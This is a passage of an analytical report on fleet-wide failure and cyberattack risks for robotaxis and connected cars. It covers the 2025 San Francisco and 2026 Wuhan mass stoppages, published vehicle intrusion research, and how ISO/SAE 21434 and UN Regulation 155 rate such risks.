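In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Physical Review E, 2019), Skanda Vivek, David Yanni, Peter Yunker and Jesse Silverberg modeled what happens to traffic when hackers disable many connected cars at once. They first simulated individual cars trying to get around the disabled ones on a multilane road. From this they developed a formula that estimates the state of a road from the density of disabled cars, and they applied it to Manhattan's street network.

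The formula comes from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered obstacles join up and block all the ways through a material. A much simplified version shows why a city can seize up suddenly. Divide each lane of a three-lane block into 20 car-length slots, and let p be the chance that a slot holds a disabled car. All three lanes are closed at the same point with probability p³, so the chance that the block is closed somewhere is

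1 − (1 − p³)²⁰.

When p is 5%, about 0.25% of blocks are closed. At 10% it is 2%, at 20% it is 15% and at 30% it is 42%, so six times as many disabled cars close about 170 times as many blocks. The second jump comes from the street network. On an endless square grid with streets closed at random, drivers can find long routes across only while fewer than half the streets are closed. The simplified city reaches that limit when p is a little over 32%.

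The real study gives lower figures because it uses Manhattan's actual streets and traffic, and measures disabled cars as a share of all cars on the road. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) summarises the results. If 20% of cars stall at random in the rush hour, traffic freezes and the city breaks up into small islands, within which a driver may inch along for a few blocks. If 10% stall, cars still creep forward, but emergency vehicles can no longer get through quickly. At quieter times of day, it takes about 20% to delay emergency vehicles this much. If 40% of the cars on the road are connected, hackers could freeze the city by stalling half of them.

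The researchers call their estimate an upper bound, so a real attack might need fewer cars. They assumed that roads are either blocked or open and left out the traffic that spills from a blocked road into its neighbours. They also stalled cars at random, whereas attackers could choose the worst places. Yunker expects cities without a regular grid, such as Boston or Atlanta, to be more fragile because they offer fewer alternative routes. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues added the spillover in a follow-up, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, and found that, given enough time, even a low fraction of hacked cars causes serious gridlock, so the 10% and 20% figures are not safe limits.

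These results come from simulation, and the researchers don't estimate how likely such an attack is. Robotaxis are still too small a share of city traffic to reach 10% by themselves, so the result applies more directly to ordinary connected cars, which are far more numerous. For robotaxi fleets, the useful finding is that harm grows much faster than the number of stopped cars, so stopping a fleet twice as large may do far more than twice the damage.

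Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025), and many cars doing so at once can close the junctions that firefighters need. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said that its cars' procedures for confirming the state of a junction dated from early deployment and that it was now refining them to match its scale (Carrier Management, 2025).

Unlike the brake study, Pimentel and Guska's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) starts from such losses, in its case at junctions during power and network failures. STAMP is a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen without any broken part. Pimentel and Guska list four losses: congestion at the junction, blocked emergency responders, crashes and injured pedestrians. Their unsafe actions include timid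 driving and a remote operator reporting that a red light is green. In their model, many vehicles and several operators communicate over one wireless network, and the vehicles are supposed to agree among themselves how to keep a junction clear.

The agreement's weak point is its dependence on wireless communication, which the scenario assumes may have failed. Pimentel and Guska require fallback rules for when an expected answer doesn't arrive, but they have only envisioned the protocols, not tested them. Even cars that communicate can block each other. Hamad and colleagues describe cars stuck at a junction because each is waiting for another to go first, and suggest that the design has to include some self-interest.

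### The advantage of a single operator

A strong argument for shared software is that an operator can record one car's near miss, correct the software and send the correction to every car, whereas a human driver's lesson from a near miss stays with that driver. In the process Marko and colleagues set out, monitoring equipment in the cars finds the fault, and the affected cars fall back to a safe state or avoid the situations in which the fault matters. Meanwhile, engineers identify the faulty software and hardware versions, then correct and retest them. After the blackout, Waymo announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it was already sending out fleet-wide updates that tell the cars about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively.

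Networking can prevent many failures by letting an operator correct a flaw across the whole fleet soon after it first appears. A software flaw that causes a dangerous failure once in a million car-hours would affect one car running round the clock about once in 114 years, so its owner would probably never know about it. In a fleet of 10,000 such cars, it would cause a failure about every four days, or about 88 a year. If the operator corrected it two weeks after the first failure, there would be about four in total.

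The safety record supports the same side. Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers is about three fewer injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 600 fewer a year at 50 million miles a quarter. Fleet-wide events would have to cause about 3,000 injury crashes every five years to cancel that benefit. If only the total number of injuries matters, a good deal of shared risk is acceptable in exchange.

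Fast correction works well for flaws that appear in one car at a time, but poorly for those that affect all the cars together. In the example, the operator could use what it learned from the first failure to protect the 9,999 cars that had not yet failed. When a shared service fails or a corrupted map takes effect everywhere, the first failure involves the whole fleet, so a correction can only help prevent later ones. Fast correction also requires a back end and update channel that work and are run by people who can be trusted. An intruder who controls them can delay the repair or send something else in its place.

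Fast updates also carry a risk, because each one could put the same mistake into every car. Operators can lower this risk by sending an update to a few cars first, or by keeping different software in different parts of the fleet. But Marko and colleagues expect pressure to make fleets as uniform as possible, because every additional variant has to be identified, corrected and retested.

According to Carrier Management, Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings believe that robotaxi operators should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure in advance that they can deal with large-scale failures.

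## Outages and intrusions that reached many vehicles at once

Robotaxi fleets have stopped in large numbers on public roads at least twice, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. As far as is publicly known, both were accidents. Researchers have demonstrated deliberate intrusions mostly on privately owned cars, which they reached through servers belonging to a carmaker or one of its suppliers. No attack is widely known to have stopped or misdirected a robotaxi fleet, so the argument for worrying about one depends on combining evidence from the accidents and the intrusions.

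### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on a Saturday and darkened the traffic lights. Waymo was running about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's count they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. Occasionally, though, the ADS also requested confirmation from a remote agent that it had judged the junction correctly. Waymo had introduced this check when its fleet was small, and the check had worked during smaller outages.

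In March 2026, city supervisors held a hearing on the blackout, the local news site The Voice of San Francisco reported. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told them that the cars coped well at first, but that by evening they were meeting more dark junctions and sending more requests. Answers came more slowly, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

This backlog is surprising given the average demand. Just over 800 cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., and 7,000 crossings over those eleven hours average about eleven a minute. Eleven agents could have kept up even if every crossing had produced a request that took a minute to answer. Waymo had about 70 agents, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, though they also served its other cities. So the requests must have come in a sharp burst, the answers must have taken far longer than a minute, or something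 else must have held them up.

Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Smith offered three guesses about what went wrong in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The agents may have lost wireless contact with the cars, the cars may have rejected every suggestion the agents sent, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests may have handled the overload badly, which would lengthen the delays beyond what a shortage of agents explains. The first guess is reasonable because the power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, but when Waymo suspended service that evening, it directed the fleet to pull over and park, which it could hardly have done if most of the cars had been out of reach. Waymo's explanation, a "concentrated spike" in requests, fits the third guess best.

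Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area, or about two for each car that entered it, according to data the company gave the state regulator. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, since Waymo did not have that many cars in the city. At two minutes each, the stops add up to 53 hours of standing cars, and the real total is probably much higher. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long their cars had obstructed traffic.

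The robotaxis were only one cause of the disruption. Police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions, and the city's rail services also cut back. But at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency director said her responders moved many of them, though SFCTA's summary gives the number they handled directly as two or more.

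Waymo's hotline for emergency crews failed at the same time as its remote assistance. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared that wait with the 30 seconds that a new state law requires. Calls to 911 meanwhile rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of documents that Fast Company obtained from the city.

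Waymo could have stopped the service earlier. Its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo then suspended the service, parked the cars and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

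Afterwards, Waymo changed the check that had caused the trouble so that cars told of a regional outage do not need to ask for help at dark junctions. The company can now send this message to the whole fleet. It also gave the hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Removing the need for requests is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them, because the number of requests grows with the fleet. But the new message also lets the back end change how every car in a region behaves at junctions, so Waymo now has to protect that message too.

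The company did not say when it would have more capacity for remote assistance. Nearly a year later, the mayor's office still considered robotaxis good in ordinary conditions but unreliable in unusual ones, and the city used geofences to keep them away from large events.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Police began to receive calls at about 8:57 p.m., Zhang reported for the Chinese news service ECNS. In a video that Reuters cited in The Standard, a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

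The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條, puts it at about 400. The outage therefore stopped about a tenth of the fleet by the first count, or about a quarter by the second. Nobody has explained what happened to the rest. Some may have been parked or charging, or may have stopped without anyone reporting them.

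The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides, and other vehicles hit several of them from behind. Police reported no injuries. The doors opened normally, but many passengers were afraid to get out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a man whose trip across the Third Ring Road took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes or so. He told reporters that his calls from the back-seat screen kept disconnecting and that he finally called the police. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a passenger who had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

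The police made a preliminary judgement that a "system failure" caused the outage. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary 凤凰网科技 published a hundred days after the outage, states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost communication with the cloud platform, which triggered the minimal risk condition and made them stop where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, but he had not investigated the outage.

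Passengers' accounts fit a fault in the back end better than a mobile network outage, though a few accounts are weak evidence for the cause of a citywide failure. An automated message in the first passenger's car blamed a network problem, as did customer service. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, his car eventually drove itself to the side of the road, so its steering, brakes and driving software were probably working. But another passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent in under 20 seconds, and that call should have failed if the mobile network had been down.

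An industry insider gave the Chinese outlet The Paper a different explanation, that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' own safety check. Both explanations may describe the same event, since a lost connection may have triggered the check.

On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said that the authorities had begun an inquiry and would publish its conclusions. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not said what went wrong or what it had changed. Waymo was more open about the San Francisco incident. It published an explanation within three days, and its managers answered questions in public, though they refused some.

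Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April and also stopped operating in several other cities. National authorities then called in officials from cities with robotaxi services or trials, told them to carry out safety checks, and stopped issuing new licences. Without a new licence, a company could not add vehicles, begin new tests or enter another city, so one operator's outage also held back its competitors. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and the authorities gradually began issuing licences again.

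By late June, Baidu's services had resumed in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing, Hefei or Wuhan, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. The returning cars had new paint and a card showing passengers where the emergency door release and hammer were. Wuhan residents saw cars on the road in July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August they could order rides in three districts. The routes were mostly suburban, and in one of the districts users waited a long time without getting a car.

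The Chinese government has proposed a road safety law with specific duties for makers of autonomous vehicles in response to the Wuhan malfunction, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident database. A new national standard, whose draft was complete by June, would require cars to reach a safe state without remote help.

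### A safe stop, a hundred times over

When a single robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, other drivers can usually steer around it. An engineer rating that stop under ISO 26262 would count their reactions towards controllability and might well conclude that stopping is safer than driving on with a fault. That rating is no longer valid when a hundred cars stop at once, because the drivers behind them have nowhere to go. In Wuhan, stopping was dangerous even for one car because it happened on an expressway.

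Smith objects to the definition that allows this. For years he has asked SAE to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, as no human driver would, arguably belongs at level 3, not level 4. His objection matters because the case for removing the driver depends on the car being able to look after itself, and the American companies that answered Senator Markey's office gave assurances that theirs could. Wuhan's cars may have behaved as intended, if their designers counted stopping in the fast lane as a safe state.

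Pulling over would be better, and a large city has enough kerb for it. At six metres per car, a hundred cars need 600 metres and 800 cars need nearly five kilometres. But a car on an elevated road may have to drive some distance to find a place to stop, and if its link has failed, it does so without remote help or any new avoidance areas that emergency officials might send. Designers have to decide how far a car may drive without a link, and the right distance probably differs between a quiet street and a ring road.

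The stopped cars also tend to gather in bad places. The robotaxis in San Francisco made up far less than the 10% of traffic needed to delay ambulances in Vivek and colleagues' simulation, but they stopped at junctions, where requests for help arose, rather than at random. Seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, and six closed a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, someone has to free particular cars in a particular order, and a system that handles each request separately cannot work out that order.

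Both operators had evidently planned for one car in trouble, not a whole fleet, even though Koopman had warned about dark traffic lights. Similar but smaller jams have occurred in San Antonio, Los Angeles and Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Some defects shared by a whole fleet never bring it to a halt. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they did not recognise smoke, after one had driven into an active emergency scene. Waymo had issued a recall a few months earlier, after several of its cars entered flooded streets. Every recalled car presumably had its fleet's defect, but the defect caused trouble in only one or a few, so the companies could correct the rest before they encountered smoke or deep water. Baidu has not reported any such early warning in its Wuhan fleet.

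### Intrusions from outside the car

In the best-known intrusion into a car, two security researchers in 2015 took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering, throttle and brakes from miles away. They did so over the mobile network, through a weakness in the car's connected entertainment system. The maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Because the same software ran in all of them, hacking one Jeep was enough to show that the others were vulnerable, whereas a worn brake hose in one car would have revealed little about the condition of others.

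Since then, researchers have increasingly gone through the manufacturer's own services instead. In 2024, a group found a flaw in one of Kia's web portals that let them remotely locate, unlock and start cars across many models. They did not need to touch a car or defeat its defences, because the cars received what looked like legitimate instructions from Kia. The company fixed the portal before the researchers published. Starting a parked car is much less dangerous than braking a moving one, but a flaw in one website affected cars across the country.

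Researchers at the security company Kaspersky remotely audited the public services of a carmaker, which they did not name, and of its contractor. According to IT-Online's account of the 2025 findings, they started from a weakness in an application that the contractor had left open to the internet and worked their way to the carmaker's telematics system, which exchanges data such as speed and location with every connected car. From there they could install altered software in a car's communication unit and reach the internal network that links the engine and the transmission. An attacker with that access could force a gear change or switch off the engine while the car was driving.

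Kaspersky says these effects are possible but does not report producing them on a public road. It also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss because the steps it describes depend on ordinary lapses such as weak passwords and unencrypted sensitive data. Artem Zinenko, who leads the team, said that a weakness at one contractor can lead to "a full compromise of all of the connected vehicles". Kaspersky's recommendations to the carmaker included having the car's communication unit check that commands are authentic.

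The contractor's role is a problem for safety engineers. ISO 26262 gives a carmaker reason to ask a brake supplier for evidence, but not a firm that runs an internal website, because that firm supplies no part of the car. Yet Kaspersky's audit found a path from that website to the engine, a working example at a carmaker of the spreading breach that Hamad and colleagues warned about.

A study of reported flaws suggests that the audit's result was not an isolated case. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 software vulnerabilities that the car industry reported between 2022 and 2024. The Polish magazine CHIP summarises their results. Ten years earlier, the flaws were concentrated in the systems that directly control the vehicle. Since then, the share in mobile apps, web services and cloud infrastructure has nearly tripled,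 and more of these flaws now rate as serious or critical. Some, such as unchanged factory passwords, take no skill to exploit.

The summary counts reported flaws, not attacks. People report flaws in the systems they examine, and web services are easier to examine from a desk than a braking computer, which requires a car. Carmakers also run far more apps and cloud services than they did ten years ago. These two causes must account for part of the rise, but the summary does not separate out their effects. Attackers also prefer targets they can examine from a desk, so attacks are probably skewed toward web services too.

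CHIP adds that competing carmakers buy the same computer chips, so a flaw in one chip's software can expose hundreds of thousands of cars of different brands to attack. Two robotaxi operators with separate servers, staff and maps might still fail at the same time if they had bought the same component, and neither could discover this shared risk from its own records.

### From accident to attack

An attacker does not have to control a fleet to stop it. If lost contact with the back end did stop the cars in Wuhan, anyone able to break that contact could have stopped them. Encryption would not have helped, because the attacker would not have needed to forge a message. The inference from accident to attack seems fairly direct, but it depends on an explanation that Baidu has never confirmed and on the assumption that somebody could disconnect a hundred cars at once. Jamming radio signals across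 a whole city would be very difficult, though disabling one server might not be.

The San Francisco outage would be less useful to an attacker, because the cars stalled after a third of the city had lost its traffic lights, and Waymo has since removed the question that overloaded its agents. The timing is more worrying, because the fire that put out the traffic lights also led the robotaxis to stall and block fire crews during the fire. An accident coincides with an emergency only through a causal chain like this or by chance, but an attacker can wait for a fire or an earthquake and then act.

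Two mass stoppages in under four months might allow a very rough estimate of how often accidental stoppages of this kind occur in fleets of that size and design. They can't be used to estimate how often attacks will happen, because that depends on what attackers want and whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses they would exploit.

The stoppages are also not evidence that an intruder could make robotaxis drive dangerously. Every car that failed in San Francisco and Wuhan simply stopped, at worst in a bad place. The fear that somebody could send false advice or altered software to a moving fleet rests on the Jeep hack, Kaspersky's audit and operators' ability to update their cars remotely. All of that evidence comes from cars built for human drivers. If the engine cuts out in one of those cars, the driver can still steer to the roadside. An empty robotaxi has no driver to do that, and its communication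 unit may be better or worse separated from its controls. Aurora leaves out any function for remote steering, which removes one way to attack its vehicles but doesn't prevent an attack through a software update. An independent audit like Kaspersky's, but of a robotaxi operator and its contractors, would reveal more about this danger than another stalled fleet.

Nobody has reported such an attack, but that is only mildly reassuring. Baidu's cars stopped in full view in Wuhan, a city of more than 12 million people, and five months later the public still did not know why. An intrusion that an operator noticed and stopped before it affected any car's driving would be far easier to keep quiet. Without an explanation for the Wuhan stoppage, other operators also cannot check whether their own cars would stop for the same reason.

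## Rating the risk of attack on vehicles

The bottom-up safety argument assumes that failures are random and have rates, but deliberate attacks are not random and have no such rates, so its probability calculations don't apply to them. For the car with two independent braking channels, the chance of both failing in the same hour was 10⁻⁸. An attacker who has found a way to switch off one channel will look for a way to switch off the other, and could then disable both at once. Exposure ratings are also unreliable for attacks. The brake study rated a loss of stability control during an evasive manoeuvre only ASIL B because drivers seldom make that manoeuvre, but malicious software can wait until a driver does.

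Redundant hardware doesn't necessarily protect against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip with, for example, a voltage glitch or an electromagnetic pulse. Some safety controllers run in lockstep, meaning two processor cores execute the same program and the chip compares their results. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, point to lockstep controllers with ASIL D certificates that proved susceptible to fault injection. Equipment for the cheapest kind of fault injection costs tens of dollars.

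### Probability or difficulty

There is still a case for putting probabilities on attacks. A company with one budget may have to choose between a second power supply for the brakes and better protection for its dispatch logins. If the risk of a power failure is given as a rate and the risk of a login attack only as a label such as "medium", the company cannot compare them, and its choice will imply a guess about how likely an attack is. *A Preliminary View on Automotive Cyber Security Management Systems*, by Schmittner, Dobaj and colleagues, mentions a project called CySiVuS that developed a single quantitative method for safety and security. The method builds on FAIR, a way of estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Insurers already make similar estimates for car theft, which is also deliberate.

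Vehicle theft has a usable rate because many thieves act independently on many cars every year. An attack on a whole robotaxi fleet has no such record, and its likelihood can change suddenly. Breier and Hou explain that the first person to attack a type of chip may need weeks or months of trial and error, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment.

An estimate of attack likelihood is useful for choosing between two defences, as long as everyone treats it as a judgement and revises it when somebody publishes a new attack method. It shouldn't go into a fault tree, because engineers would combine it with chip failure rates, which stay roughly constant for years.

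Instead, the car industry mostly grades how hard an attack would be. The idea comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. EVITA, a European research project, adapted it to cars. In the doctoral thesis *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Chalmers University of Technology), Lautenbach (2025) calls EVITA the pioneer of risk rating for vehicle electronics. EVITA also proposed the four classes of harm used in the current standard: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

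Some analysts don't rate how difficult an attack would be. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) applies the car industry's method to energy storage systems and finds 37 threats, but doesn't rate their feasibility because that would require data about a particular site. Every threat then needs treatment based on its impact alone. This is cautious, but it gives little help to a team that can fund only ten countermeasures.

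### One false trip, step by step

The method is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and is set out in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard under which Tesla holds its certificate. ISO and SAE worked on the standard from 2016 and published it in August 2021, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023). The ratings below are for the misuse of a robotaxi fleet's dispatch service. They are illustrative, and another team might choose differently.

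Engineers first list the assets that need protecting and the property of each that matters. Here the asset is the trip order that dispatch sends to a car, and the property is integrity, meaning that the order comes from the operator and nobody has altered it. They also describe the damage if the property is lost. In this case, the car would drive to a place nobody requested and wait there, perhaps with a passenger inside.

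**Threat scenarios.** Next they describe how someone could violate that property. Many teams use the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An intruder who signs in as a dispatcher and sends a false order is spoofing.

**Impact.** The team rates the damage in each of the four classes as negligible, moderate, major or severe. These criteria derive from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). The safety impact of one misdirected car might be moderate, since the ADS still drives carefully and the passenger at worst would have to get out in an unpleasant place. The privacy impact might also be moderate, because the login reveals where the passenger is going. If the team takes the highest of the four ratings, as *A Cross-Domain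 TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* does, the overall impact is moderate.

An attacker could send the order in at least two ways. An outsider could trick a dispatcher into giving up a login, learn how the software works and then send the order. A dishonest dispatcher could simply type it.

The standard gives three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack path but doesn't require any of them. One method adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack.

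| Factor | Scale | Outsider with a stolen login | Dishonest dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 4 (up to a month) | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 3 (proficient) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | 7 (confidential) | 7 (confidential) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 (easy) | 0 |
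| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke tools) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 15 | 7 |

A sum up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low and 25 or more as very low. The outsider's path is therefore medium and the dispatcher's is high. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that when several paths lead to the same threat, the highest rating applies. The feasibility of this threat is therefore high.

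A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. When feasibility is high, moderate impact gives 3 and severe impact gives 5, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). One false trip for one car has a risk value of 3.

The company then treats the risk by avoiding it, reducing it, sharing it (for instance with an insurer) or retaining it. It could reduce this risk by requiring a second employee to confirm unusual orders. If it shares the risk, or retains it because of an assumption, it must record the reason as a "cybersecurity claim", which it may later have to monitor.

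### From one car to four thousand

If the same login can send orders to every car, the intruder could send the whole fleet to the streets around a fire. A month of preparation, spread over a fleet of 4,000, comes to about 11 minutes per car, but the method has no factor for that, so the feasibility points stay the same. The impact becomes severe because people could die if the cars block fire engines and ambulances, and this raises the risk value from 3 to 5.

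The ratings differ only because the single car was rated mild. A team that remembered the ambulance delayed during the San Francisco blackout might rate even one misdirected car as severe.

| False orders sent to | Impact | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car, on a quiet street | Moderate | High | 3 |
| One car, in an ambulance's way | Severe | High | 5 |
| 100 cars | Severe | High | 5 |
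| 4,000 cars | Severe | High | 5 |

The last three rows are the same because severe is the highest rating. The scale was made for judging what could happen to the people in and around one vehicle, so a single death already gets the top rating. Breier and Hou note that the standard rates impact for road users, so an operator's own losses, such as the months Baidu spent without a service in Wuhan, count only if the company adds a category for them, which the standard allows.

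Limiting each login to 100 cars could cut the harm of the worst attack by a factor of 40, or by much more given how traffic jams grow, but the risk value would stay at 5. Requiring a second employee might raise the window of opportunity to "difficult" on both paths. The dispatcher's path would then score 17 and the outsider's 24, the threat would fall to medium, and the risk value would drop to 4. Under this method, a defence can lower the risk value by making an attack harder but not by keeping it small. A conscientious team can write the number of cars into its damage scenarios, though the scale doesn't call for it.

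### How firm the ratings are

The points also depend heavily on which attacker the engineers assume. For example, a chip that checks whether a software update is genuine may have no special protection against an electromagnetic pulse that makes it skip the check. Breier and Hou give the first person to find the right pulse 27 points, mostly because the search takes up to six months, and the feasibility rating is very low. Once someone has published the method, repeating it takes a week or less. An attacker who repeats it on a spare part at home scores 11 (high), a mechanic with access to the car for a few hours or days scores 15 (medium), and a stranger who must remove the part and put it back unnoticed scores 21 (low). If the impact is major, the risk value for the same chip can be anything from 1 to 4.

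Industry practitioners cited by Breier and Hou also found that the points gave inconsistent results, largely because analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

The standard's other two example methods give steadier answers, but for a bad reason. One of them looks only at the route of the attack and rates everything that requires physical access as very low. The other borrows a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws:

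E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V is the attack route, C the complexity of the attack, P the privileges it requires and U whether it needs a user's cooperation. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low. Under either method, an open debugging port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. For a fleet this is a serious mistake, since an attacker may need physical access to only one car, or one part from a scrapyard, to get a key that works on all the others.

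Breier and Hou propose assessing a separate property of an attack, which they call leverage. Leverage is "local" if the attack affects only the unit in the attacker's hands, and "extended" if it yields something that works on other units or defeats a check on which the car's other protections depend. If an attack path has extended leverage and major or severe impact, the company must show by testing that the chip resists the attack. Until then, analysts must rate the chip as if it had no resistance. The method covers only hardware attacks, and it changes the evidence required without changing the impact rating, but assessing leverage would have distinguished one misdirected car from 4,000. Breier and Hou tried the method on a sample design and ten published attacks, so nobody yet knows how it would work across a whole company.

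The standard also defines cybersecurity assurance levels, from CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous design, review and testing should be, somewhat as the ASILs do for safety. They appear in an annex, with an example that derives the level from the impact and the attack route, so physical attacks get the lowest levels here too. Unlike an ASIL, a CAL has no target failure rate. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 develops the levels further and adds "targeted attack feasibility", which is how difficult an attack should be once the protections are in place. It was still under publication when Breier and Hou wrote in October 2026, five years after the standard came out.

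Lautenbach and colleagues from Chalmers and elsewhere criticise the standard over companies' processes. They found that carmakers struggle to keep their risk assessments consistent across dozens of suppliers and over the life of a vehicle. The standard also blurs the line between handling a vulnerability and handling an incident, and it leaves out analysis after an incident. The last gap seems the most important for fleets, given how little anyone has learned from Wuhan. Lautenbach is not a hostile critic, since he helped to develop a rating method that influenced the standard, and the group has sent its proposals to the responsible ISO committee. Fixing these processes would not change the upper limit of the impact scale.

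### Approval before sale

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but in much of the world companies must carry out a risk assessment under *UN Regulation No. 155*, a rule from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) whose current text dates from 2025. Lautenbach counts at least 54 countries bound by it, including those of the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and it has applied in full since July 2024. A companion rule, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates.

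Under Regulation 155, a public authority first assesses the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks from development until the last car of the type leaves the road. The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The carmaker must assess the risks exhaustively, including those from external systems the vehicle interacts with, and put proportionate protections in place. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, and it must refuse approval if the carmaker has ignored any threat listed in the regulation's annex. After approval, the carmaker reports at least once a year on attacks and on whether its protections still work. If the reports are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

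The list begins with back-end servers. It includes staff who abuse their privileges, outsiders who break in over the internet or in person, and attacks that stop a server from providing services the vehicles rely on. This covers the dishonest dispatcher, and an outage like Wuhan's if somebody caused it on purpose. Carmakers must also show how they manage their dependence on suppliers and service providers, which gives them a legal reason to question contractors like the one through which Kaspersky's researchers got in.

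The regulation protects fleets less than the list suggests. For servers, it requires only unspecified "security controls" and, where vehicles depend on a server, measures to recover from an outage. It does not limit how many vehicles one command can reach. The tests it prescribes cover only vehicles, so an authority may never try to break into a dispatch server and may know about it only from documents.

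The duties also fall on the vehicle's manufacturer, but another company may fit the self-driving equipment and run the dispatch service. The countries that apply the regulation are working on part of this problem. In early 2026, France and the United Kingdom submitted proposals on vehicles that a second company builds on or transforms after approval, according to a list of documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

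### A certificate for the whole service

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, proposed certifying the service as well as the car. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues describe the scheme in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. French law already treats a driverless transport service as one system, made up of type-approved vehicles and their technical installations, and requires approved outside bodies to give an opinion on its safety before it opens. PRISSMA would add detailed security evaluation to these requirements.

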